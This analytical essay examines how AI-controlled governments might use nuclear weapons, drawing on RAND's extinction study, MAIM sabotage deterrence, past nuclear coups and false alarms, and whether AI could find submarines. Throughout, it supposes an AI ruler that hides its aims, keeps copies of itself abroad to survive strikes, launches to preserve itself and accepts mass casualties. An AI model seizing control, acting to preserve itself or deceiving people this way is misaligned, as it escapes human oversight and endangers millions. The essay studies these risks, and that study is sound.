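Congress requested the National Academies' independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own and gave no death toll. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on harvests, with some of the largest gaps in knowledge about fires and their smoke. It also noted that some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals, when about half is more likely. The largest scenario it suggested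 for future research has 2,000 warheads. A United Nations panel is due to publish another study in 2027.

The 6 billion figure is an upper estimate for an AI-controlled government, since it assumes a war between the countries with the two largest arsenals. The actual toll would depend on which country the AI controlled and who fired back. A regime with North Korea's 60 warheads could not produce nearly as much smoke, though it could still kill millions of people directly.

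### Could AI kill everyone with them?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND, a research organization that has worked on nuclear strategy since the Cold War, examined whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The team of three started from the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

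They concluded that nuclear weapons probably wouldn't be enough to cause human extinction, even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and spread out for everyone to be hit directly. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and burning the most fuel-dense places would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would survive and could rebuild the species.

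The team worried more about other weapons. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone if AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred million tons of certain industrial greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people after society collapsed. An AI that already ruled a nuclear state would have much of that control, and could order people to do most of what it would otherwise have to persuade them to do. But it could not outlast a collapse while it still needed people to run power stations and make chips.

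The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on extinction risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that the danger from AI shouldn't be judged by whether it could kill everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the country to surrender. An AI that gained control by forcing a surrender could decide later what to do with everyone else.

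This is a fair criticism of how widely RAND's result applies, although the example leaves out the German army, which was already in the country when the bombs fell. RAND's finding that nuclear war would leave survivors is little help in estimating how many people a government would have to threaten to make its rivals give in.

### What could outsiders threaten?

Other states would also need to deter the regime from using its weapons. If one person rules through AI, deterrence works much as it does now, because the ruler lives in the country that retaliation would destroy. Ross explains that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's own harvests, which scientists call "self-assured destruction." Neither prospect would obviously deter an AI ruler, which doesn't need food.

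Nobody knows what an AI ruler would value, but it would need working hardware to achieve almost anything. Today that hardware depends on people to repair power lines, replace failed parts and run chip factories. Until robots can do this work, a threat to the state's cities would also threaten the AI's survival, even if it cared nothing for the people living there. But the regime might reasonably doubt that outsiders would carry out such a threat, because doing so would kill millions of the regime's victims.

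Data centers look like a better target. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the data centers used to develop the most advanced AI are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Conventional missiles could destroy them and kill relatively few people, so a threat to strike them is more believable than a threat to strike cities.

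An AI ruler could protect itself by keeping copies of itself elsewhere, including in other countries. Running a trained model takes much less hardware than training one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better algorithms and ways of spreading training across many sites will eventually make big data centers unnecessary even for training frontier AI.

If the AI had no such copies, destroying its data centers would remove the country's ruler in one blow, and outsiders would be tempted to try it without provocation. Knowing this, the AI would have reason to launch at the first sign of incoming missiles, or to set up a simpler system to launch for it after it was destroyed. Threatening the data centers would therefore damage strategic stability, whoever made the threat.

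The risks an AI would take would also depend on how long it expected to rule. If it expected to rule for thousands of years, it would have a great deal to lose and might be more cautious than any human leader. Gaining a province ten years sooner would hardly be worth a 1% risk of destruction. But an AI that expected its enemies to shut it down next month would lose little by taking such a risk.

So deterrence would need promises as well as threats. Outsiders would have to convince the AI that it could keep something it valued if it held back, and the most obvious offer is to let it stay in power. Many people would find that intolerable, but if outsiders offered nothing, a nuclear-armed ruler would have no reason for restraint.

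### Acting before the regime is secure

Because a secure regime would be so hard to remove or deter, outsiders have a reason to act early. If L is 1,000, outsiders who act now weigh 500 against 110. Suppose that in five years the regime has automated its army and tightened its control of the missile force, so that the chance of success falls to 0.2 and the chance of nuclear retaliation rises to 0.3. Outsiders would then weigh 200 against 310 and decide not to act.

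In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this kind of incentive. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a rival that controlled such a system could dominate everyone else, and losing control of it would endanger everyone. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

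*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes attacks that would escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. It cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and the US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's as precedents. If the threat of attack were enough to make states hold back their own AI projects, nobody would have to attack.

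Sabotage appeals to outsiders because they stand to lose much less from it than from an invasion. If it has a 30% chance of working, a direct loss of 1 unit and a 1% risk of nuclear war, the expected gain is 30 and the expected loss is 11 even when L is only 100, so outsiders would sabotage a regime they would not dare to invade. But this advantage disappears if the risk of nuclear war reaches 3%, and both of the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

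Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the risk could rise in this way. AI projects will probably improve their defenses against hackers and spies, perhaps by using AI to fix software flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, missiles would be the only threat left. A state might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. They think deterrence by sabotage deserves study but would be temporary, and they can't say whether it or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

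Other critics doubt that states could monitor their rivals well enough to use the threat sensibly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, makes a similar argument in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and also questions whether sabotage could stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would be just as poorly informed in a race without MAIM, and that inspections and regular talks would help. They would treat fully autonomous AI research as a red line, since it might produce superintelligence within months or years. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond.

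The threat of sabotage may also be a weak deterrent. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still push a state away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on defenses, and that a state that ignores every warning reveals its intentions to its rivals. Their answer is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, but a weaker defense of it as a deterrent.

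MAIM leaves a large gap in protection against AI-controlled government because it depends on watching for superintelligence. A president could stage a coup with obedient AI that falls well short of superintelligence, and a defense ministry could gradually come to follow its AI's advice without building a new data center. In either case, foreign spies might see nothing worth sabotaging. A would-be dictator could even use the threat of foreign attack to justify secrecy and emergency powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether MAIM would concentrate power in this way.

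Some RAND researchers would rather make countries harder to hurt. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for the United States to prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks without trying to slow AI down. In the example, greater resilience lowers L. Countries that expect to survive a rival's AI have less reason to start a war over it, but also less reason to rescue the people living under it.

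### Four governments compared

The table below combines the two checks. It uses the earlier numbers, on the assumption that all four governments do the same amount of harm each year. Outsiders expect the human dictatorships to last 20 years and the AI-controlled governments to last 200.

| Government | Who could remove it from inside | p × L | c + q × D | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
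| Human dictatorship without nuclear weapons | Soldiers, officials, crowds | 50 | 10 | Can invade |
| Human dictatorship with nuclear weapons | Soldiers, officials, crowds | 50 | 110 | Stay out and wait |
| AI-controlled government without nuclear weapons | Very few people | 500 | 10 | Have strong reason to invade |
| AI-controlled government with nuclear weapons | Very few people | 500 | 110 | Invade and risk nuclear war |

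Other countries can tolerate waiting out a human dictator who has nuclear weapons, because the dictator will die and the successor may be better. The wait can be long, as in North Korea, where the third generation of one family is now in power. An AI ruler may never have a successor, so other countries could not count on waiting for a better one.

The last row probably makes invasion look too easy, since an automated army would fight back. If that army cut the chance of a successful invasion to 0.1, outsiders would weigh 100 against 110 and stay out. If the government had the same army but no nuclear weapons, they would weigh 100 against 10 and still attack. In this example, the government deters an invasion only if it has both the automated army and nuclear weapons.

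### Blackmail, better weapons and containment

Nuclear weapons have a poor record of forcing other countries to change course. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had them, yet it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe. This gives good reason to doubt that an AI-controlled government could conquer its neighbors by threatening them. But the weapons could still shield that government from outsiders, because they would only need to deter an invasion.

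Past attempts to force concessions with nuclear threats may also be a poor guide to what an AI ruler could achieve. Human leaders struggle to convince others that they would start a nuclear war over a province, because they would suffer in it too. An AI that cared less about retaliation could make the same threat more convincingly. It might also have robots to occupy the territory afterward, which nuclear weapons can't do.

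A very capable AI might not need nuclear weapons. RAND's team thought engineered pathogens were more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If so, removing the government's nuclear weapons would achieve little.

But AI good enough to run a government may arrive well before AI that can invent and mass-produce such weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies as a reason to doubt that gains in AI will turn quickly into military dominance, and note that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. A group that seized a nuclear state would have its missiles on the first day. Those missiles would deter better than a secret weapon, since everyone already knows what they do. Nuclear weapons therefore matter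 most while a new regime is not yet far ahead of its rivals, which is also when outsiders would be most tempted to attack.

If AI took control of one nuclear state, the other eight could try to contain it with their own arsenals. This would work only if the AI ruler wanted to avoid retaliation and the other states' weapons could survive a first strike, even by an AI that is good at finding them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some grounds for optimism about the balance of power, because they think a state would need a large lead in AI to dominate the others and rivals could stay close by stealing its models. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level can keep out the best-equipped states.

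However, theft would be a risky way to keep up with a country that its own AI had taken over, because the thieves might bring home a system with the same aims as the one they were trying to contain.

Containment would also mean abandoning the people inside the country, 1.4 billion of them if it were China. And it would have to work for as long as the regime lasted. If a standoff between nuclear states carried a 1% chance of war each year, the chance of at least one war would be about 40% over 50 years and 87% over 200.

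## What coups, fallen rulers and false alarms in history show

Dictators have had far more to fear from their own soldiers than from foreign armies. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power through force or public pressure between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes rulers who died naturally in office or left under the normal rules.

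| How the ruler fell | Rulers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Foreigners removed only about one in twenty of these rulers, even though hardly any had nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, so nuclear weapons would have done little to protect a typical dictator. They also don't protect a ruler from his own colleagues or army. The Soviet leadership voted Nikita Khrushchev out in 1964, and Pakistan's army overthrew Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in 1999, the year after the country tested its first bombs.

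Nuclear weapons become more valuable to a ruler if AI stops insiders from removing the ruler. If AI had prevented every coup, uprising and pressure campaign in the table, 36 removals would remain, and foreigners carried out 16 of them (44%). If the ruler were itself an AI, which can't be shot, foreign intervention would be the only row left. Nuclear weapons could have saved one in twenty of the fallen dictators, but they would block the last known way to remove an AI ruler.

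This arithmetic probably understates the change, because it keeps the number of foreign interventions at 16. Foreign governments that want to remove a ruler often prefer to encourage the country's own generals to do it, as the United States did before South Vietnam's army overthrew Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963. Such cases count as coups. If the generals no longer commanded anyone, those governments would have to invade or leave the ruler in place.

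Dictators also fall in different ways now. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* describes an update of Svolik's data to 2012, in which coups accounted for as much as half of all removals in the 1960s and 1970s but later fell below 10%. The share due to revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War. (These shares seem to cover a wider range of departures than the table does.) Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* attributes much of the fall in coups to the decline of military regimes, where a coup is the usual way to change leaders. Coups have since made a partial comeback, with soldiers taking power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023. A robot army that obeyed its ruler would protect him from both revolts and coups, so neither trend would offer much hope to the people he ruled.

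Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) built a dataset that follows regimes instead of individual rulers, up to 2010. If one general ousts another and the same group stays in charge, Svolik records a fall but they don't. This difference would matter a great deal under rule through AI, where a successful plotter might take command of the same machines.

### The general who waited

Insiders have sometimes challenged a nuclear-armed government, leaving the people in charge of the weapons unsure whom to obey. On the night of April 21, 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. A French team was preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara.

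Bruno Tertrais reconstructs the next four days in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), a collection of case studies. The team had planned the test for May 1 because the device wasn't ready, but de Gaulle brought the test forward after learning of the putsch. Maurice Challe, who led the rebels, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test, and asked him not to set off his "little bomb" but to "keep it for us." Thiry knew Challe from the air force and gave him a vague answer.

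Thiry hesitated for about a day. Meanwhile, the commander of French forces in the Sahara joined the rebels and told every unit there to obey Challe. The colonel who ran the base distrusted his armored troops so much that he kept them out in the desert sun on the pretext of an exercise. Engineers sent out an empty convoy under guard as a decoy and drove the bomb's core to the test tower in a small Citroën. They detonated the device at dawn on April 25, about four hours after the generals in Algiers had given up.

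In an old version of the story, de Gaulle blew up the bomb to keep it from the rebels. Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, concluded after talking to former French officials that this was false. Tertrais rejects both versions. Three men who worked with de Gaulle said that he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge, and that he could have had the device destroyed at once if he had feared its capture. Thiry, who was at the site, does seem to have worried about capture. He went ahead in a sandstorm that would normally have postponed the test, and the explosion produced around one kiloton instead of the expected 6 to 18.

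The rebels could hardly have used the device as a weapon, because an automatic mechanism in the tower did the final assembly and the bomb was not designed to be moved. They might have bargained with it, but Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire* (2022) notes that Tertrais found no evidence of a serious plan to seize it.

Thiry neither refused his president nor obeyed the rebels, and the putsch ran out of support while he waited. A machine in his place would have needed a rule about which general to believe, written by someone who had foreseen this situation. It might have obeyed Paris immediately, or it might have obeyed whoever controlled its communications, and the base depended on Algiers for supplies and regional defense.

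### Red Guards at the weapons factory

China's crisis lasted much longer. In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the Communist Party, and encouraged young radicals called Red Guards to attack officials. China had tested its first nuclear bomb two years earlier. Its warheads belonged to a storage organization called 22 Base, which was separate from the troops who operated the missiles.

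Mark Stokes's chapter on China in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* describes how the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution reached the weapons program. Engineers at the main weapons factory, in Qinghai province, split into rival factions. In October 1966 the new missile force fired a live nuclear warhead over populated parts of western China, a test that seemed unauthorized to some people. The following January, a group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons program, had them intercepted. In February the military commander in Xinjiang threatened to take over the nuclear test base unless Mao restrained the Red Guards.

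Later that month soldiers in Qinghai retook a newspaper office from Red Guards and killed 169 civilians. Premier Zhou Enlai then put the province under martial law and sent the army to run the factory. China is not known to have lost a warhead. But in October 1969, Defense Minister Lin Biao raised the armed forces' readiness, apparently without asking Mao, who saw it as close to a coup.

By 1969 the army had begun moving its central warhead store to tunnels in the mountains of Shaanxi province. Stokes thinks the unrest may explain the move, but so may fear of a Soviet attack, and surveyors had already identified the area in 1958. He also traces China's habit of keeping warheads away from missiles partly to this period. If he is right, carrying out a Chinese launch order now takes as many people as it does partly because past leaders didn't trust their own forces. Leaders with the same worry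 today might prefer to replace those people with AI. However, Stokes calls the historical data limited, and no records from Chinese archives have established who could have armed a warhead in 1967.

### Three briefcases in Moscow

On August 18, 1991, senior Soviet officials put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest at his holiday home in Crimea. They included the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, the security service. Gorbachev had a briefcase called the Cheget, a portable terminal from which he could authorize a nuclear launch. Yazov and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev, had the other two briefcases, and both supported the coup.

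Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translated testimony that prosecutors took from the officers who looked after Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase during the coup against him. At 4:32 p.m. their equipment showed that all its links had failed. Vladimir Kirillov, the officer in charge of the watch, asked a KGB general what was happening, and the general told him it was none of his business. The relief crew that arrived the next morning had heard nothing about the coup, and a border guard gave them a radio so they could listen to the news. That afternoon the officers on watch followed an order from Moscow to leave with the briefcase, and someone erased its memory. These officers were supposed to take orders only from the president, but none of them tried to stop the plotters.

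According to Tsypkin, the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force resisted by agreeing to keep the plotters from sending orders to the strategic nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining briefcases, and nobody gave one to Gennady Yanaev, the vice president the plotters had installed as leader. The general staff could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack without a president's authorization.

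Nikolai Sokov's account in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* is more alarming. He believes that when Gorbachev's briefcase went silent, the other two became fully functional. The plotters then raised the alert level of the nuclear forces on August 19, bypassing the commanders who opposed them. A submarine commander recalled that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk remembered crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft for the first time in his experience and receiving envelopes with the arming codes. The alert lasted a few hours.

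The two accounts are easier to reconcile if raising the alert and ordering a launch required different powers, because the commanders may then have blocked a launch without being able to stop an alert. Sokov doesn't know whether the plotters could have launched if there had been no warning of an attack. He relies on a few people's memories, Tsypkin relies partly on "well-informed sources," and much about the system is still secret. *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that observers at the time believed the plotters had all the launch codes. Two weeks after the coup, the US senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons and came away unreassured (National Security Archive, 2021).

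In Sokov's reading, removing the president from nuclear command required the cooperation of only three people: the head of the KGB, who controlled Gorbachev's guards and telephones, and the two men who held the other nuclear briefcases. Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, responded by taking guards and communications away from the KGB. As far as either author knows, they didn't change the nuclear command system. An AI that ran a leader's communications would be in the same position as the KGB, and could isolate the leader without having to persuade any guards.

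Codes protected the weapons better when the Soviet Union broke up that winter. Missiles remained in Ukraine, and some of the officers responsible for delivery systems swore loyalty to the new state, but they reportedly could not arm the warheads. Experts in Russia's rocket forces thought Ukraine could have gained operational control in nine months, so anyone who takes control of a country and keeps it long enough can probably get past the codes.

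### The road to Voronezh-45

On June 24, 2023, fighters from the Wagner Group, a private army that Russia had used in Ukraine, drove toward Moscow in a mutiny against the military leadership. Part of the force turned east, toward a nuclear weapons storage base called Voronezh-45. The Reuters investigation *Wagner fighters neared Russian nuclear base during revolt* (2023) used videos and interviews to trace this group as far as the town of Talovaya, about 100 kilometers from the base. The Moscow Times' *Wagner Neared Russian Nuclear Base During Rebellion* (2023) reports that a resident saw the fighters stay in the town until Sunday and then turn back.

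Kyrylo Budanov, Ukraine's head of military intelligence, told Reuters that some Wagner fighters had reached the nuclear base during their mutiny, intending to seize small nuclear devices, but found the storage doors shut. He gave no evidence, and Ukraine was at war with Russia. An unnamed source close to the Kremlin supported part of his account. The White House said it had seen no sign that nuclear weapons were in danger, and the Russian government's spokesman dismissed the story as fake news, according to TASS's *Kremlin rejects Kiev’s claim Wagner fighters reached nuclear base during mutiny*.

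Even if the doors had been open, the fighters would have had trouble using any nuclear weapons inside. Matt Korda told Reuters that Russia stores its weapons partly disassembled, and that arming one would take specialized equipment and help from the directorate that guards them.

The behavior of the ordinary army is better documented and more worrying for a government. A Russian security source told Reuters that two military formations received orders to resist Wagner and did nothing. Other units were outgunned or sympathized with the mutineers, and some assumed the Kremlin had sent Wagner until President Vladimir Putin spoke on television at ten in the morning. The mutiny still failed, and a European intelligence source said its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, gave up when he realized too few soldiers would join him. A robot army with working communications would have fought Wagner on the first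 order, which would have made Putin safer, along with any successor who seized the same controls.

No unauthorized group is known to have gained a usable weapon in any of these four crises, but four is a small sample. Even if each crisis had carried a one in three chance of a group gaining one, there would still have been about a 20% chance of it happening in none of them.

### Two American improvisations

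In the United States, officials have twice tried to restrain a president they distrusted. In the summer of 1974, Richard Nixon was close to resigning over Watergate, and people around him worried about his drinking and his state of mind. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. Nobody has produced a written copy of the instruction, and accounts differ on whether it dealt with nuclear weapons or troops in Washington.

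On January 8, 2021, two days after supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, to ask what would stop Trump from ordering a nuclear strike. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that Milley then called in the officers who handle launch orders at the Pentagon, reminded them that he was part of the procedure, and had each confirm that they understood. Milley later told the Senate that he had not tried to put himself in the chain of command. His defenders said he was reviewing existing rules, but critics accused him of interfering with an elected president's authority.

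Neither president gave a nuclear order, so nobody knows whether these checks would have worked. The checks had no legal basis beyond each official's existing role, and a president who heard about them could have dismissed that official.

Both men could act because launch orders passed through people they could telephone. If software assembled and sent the orders, a worried official would have to get someone to change the software, which would be slower and easier for the president to notice. But the change would leave a record, and Congress could openly require such a check in the software, which would be better than relying on a general's courage.

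### Three false alarms

The people in these crises doubted whoever was giving the orders. In a false alarm, they have to doubt the machine.

On November 9, 1979, screens at the US warning command in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live computers. Officers compared the display with independent data from satellites and radars, saw no attack, and ended the alarm within about six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without him aboard. Software could make the same comparison, provided the false data had not reached every source.

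Stanislav Petrov's contribution is harder to automate. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov, the duty officer, didn't trust the system and reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes him as choosing not to alert his superiors, but Petrov said he rang them and reported a malfunction. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and the officers above him might also have doubted a report of five missiles.

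A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why Petrov was right to be suspicious. Suppose there was a 1 in 100,000 chance of a real attack that night and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the new system would raise a false alarm. Even if the system never missed a real attack, an alarm would be genuine only about 1% of the time. If international tension made an attack ten times as likely, that figure would rise to about 9%. An AI could do this calculation as easily as a person, but the result depends on the starting estimate, and an AI whose designers had told it to expect an attack would reach a different answer from Petrov's.

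On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached them. Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase and waited, at a time when relations with the United States were good. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Tsypkin notes that Yeltsin told the press about the briefcase immediately. The briefcase had by then become a symbol of political authority, so he may have had reasons to make the episode sound dramatic.

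People have long argued over whether the world survived such episodes through luck. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful and that none of the technical incidents came very close to disaster. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that better controls have made false alarms much less likely, though AI could make the system fail in new ways.

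The record of false alarms is biased toward optimism, because few historians would have survived to study one that led to full nuclear war. The bias is smaller for coups and mutinies, since many people would have survived the theft of a bomb and could have recorded it. The officers Tertrais describes were careful, but we can't tell from the record how often equally careful officers would have failed. The record also includes no case in which AI assessed the warning, so we can't learn from it how willing an officer in Petrov's position today would be to overrule a system that had been right for years.

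### A machine for retaliating after the leaders are dead

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear command. In the early 1980s its leaders feared that American missiles in West Germany and on submarines could kill them within minutes, before they could order a response. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, and it entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Bruce Blair's research, from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

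In their accounts, Perimeter was normally dormant. In a crisis the leadership could switch it on, which authorized retaliation in advance. The system then monitored sensors for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and checked whether its links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire special rockets that flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles, many of which could take off without any action by their crews.

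Perimeter therefore automated the judgment that the leaders had probably died and the sending of the order to the missiles. People still decided whether to switch it on and whether to launch. The designers had considered a version without the officers in the bunker, but according to Yarynich the military rejected it. Russia has never published the details, so outsiders can't confirm that the officers were always there, or that they still are. A commander of Russia's rocket forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

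Yarynich argued that Perimeter, like any secure second-strike system, made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait. The same would hold for an AI ruler worried about a strike on its data centers. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack. A failure of Perimeter's sensors and communication links during a crisis could also have passed the decision to launch to officers who could not reach anyone above them.

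Perimeter is the closest historical precedent for giving a machine part of the decision to launch, but it used sensors and fixed rules rather than AI. The officers in the bunker were also a much weaker check than Petrov, who could compare the alarm with other sensors and telephone his superiors. The officers would have had to decide alone, after the system indicated that their country was under nuclear attack and their leaders were probably dead.

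## Engineering estimates of whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

Nuclear weapons protect a government only if some of them would survive an attack. As long as some would, an AI-controlled nuclear state is safe from invasion, but its nuclear-armed rivals are also safe and can contain it. If AI lets one country destroy another's whole arsenal before anyone can fire it, the country with the best AI could dominate the rest.

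An AI-controlled government with the best AI could disarm the states that were containing it. If its AI had fallen behind, outsiders could disarm it and then invade at much less risk. The first case seems more likely because the countries closest to being able to run a government with AI also have the most capable AI.

Even if every arsenal could survive an attack, containment would have limits. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake to risk a nuclear war. Similarly, a state with far better AI than its rivals could win wars against countries without nuclear weapons, as long as it did not attack the nuclear powers' own territory.

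### RAND's warning for 2040

In 2017 RAND held three workshops, each with 15 to 19 people, on what AI might do to nuclear strategy. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, reported that participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability, but not on how. RAND's press release, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), called AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and said the greater danger was that AI would encourage people to take potentially apocalyptic risks.

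Geist and Lohn sorted the experts into three camps. "Complacents" thought finding hidden weapons would be too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might succeed, or might frighten other countries by seeming to. "Subversionists" expected enemies to trick the AI with false data. When the second workshop split into groups, one group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent machine-learning researcher, replied that states could fool the tracking.

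The paper's most useful point is that a tracking system is dangerous even if it only looks capable. A country that believes, even wrongly, that it is about to lose its weapons may fire them early or build more.

### How many weapons would survive?

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 15 weapons survive. The chance that none survive is 0.95^300, or about 2 in 10 million. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.8% per weapon to have an even chance of destroying all 300.

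| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that five or fewer survive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 15 | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 6 | 0.2% | 44% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 92% |
| 99.8% | 0.6 | 55% | Over 99.9% |

Improving from 95% to 99% gains a great deal for an attacker willing to accept five nuclear explosions at home, but little for an attacker that can't accept any.

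Nuclear experts have long disagreed about whether to plan for an attacker who would accept some retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, described the dispute to 80,000 Hours in March 2026, in a joint interview with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. He said most academics think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating, so destroying the other nine tenths achieves nothing. US policy has long favored "damage limitation," on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

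An AI ruler might accept far more damage than any human government would. A commenter on the forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI could restore itself from backups and might not mind losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything. Once it no longer needed people to maintain its hardware, an AI ruler might therefore attack at a much lower expected success rate than a human leader would require.

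### Finding submarines

The calculation treats each weapon separately, but a submarine's weapons survive or sink together. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine at sea.

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but only low-frequency sound travels far underwater. The oceans are enormous and increasingly noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic sensors that react to a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up a wake on the surface.

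*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes searching the oceans with a large fleet of radar satellites, plus laser satellites that can detect submarines up to 200 meters down in clear weather. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects the satellites to catch only glimpses of submarines, so underwater drones would have to track them continuously.

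The drones are a weak point in the plan because, as Winter-Levy notes, most can't stay at sea for long or communicate far without giving themselves away. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that watching even the narrow passages British and Chinese submarines use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve too. Defenders can also jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, and guard the waters near home where Russia and China keep their submarines. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second strike for at least 20 years.

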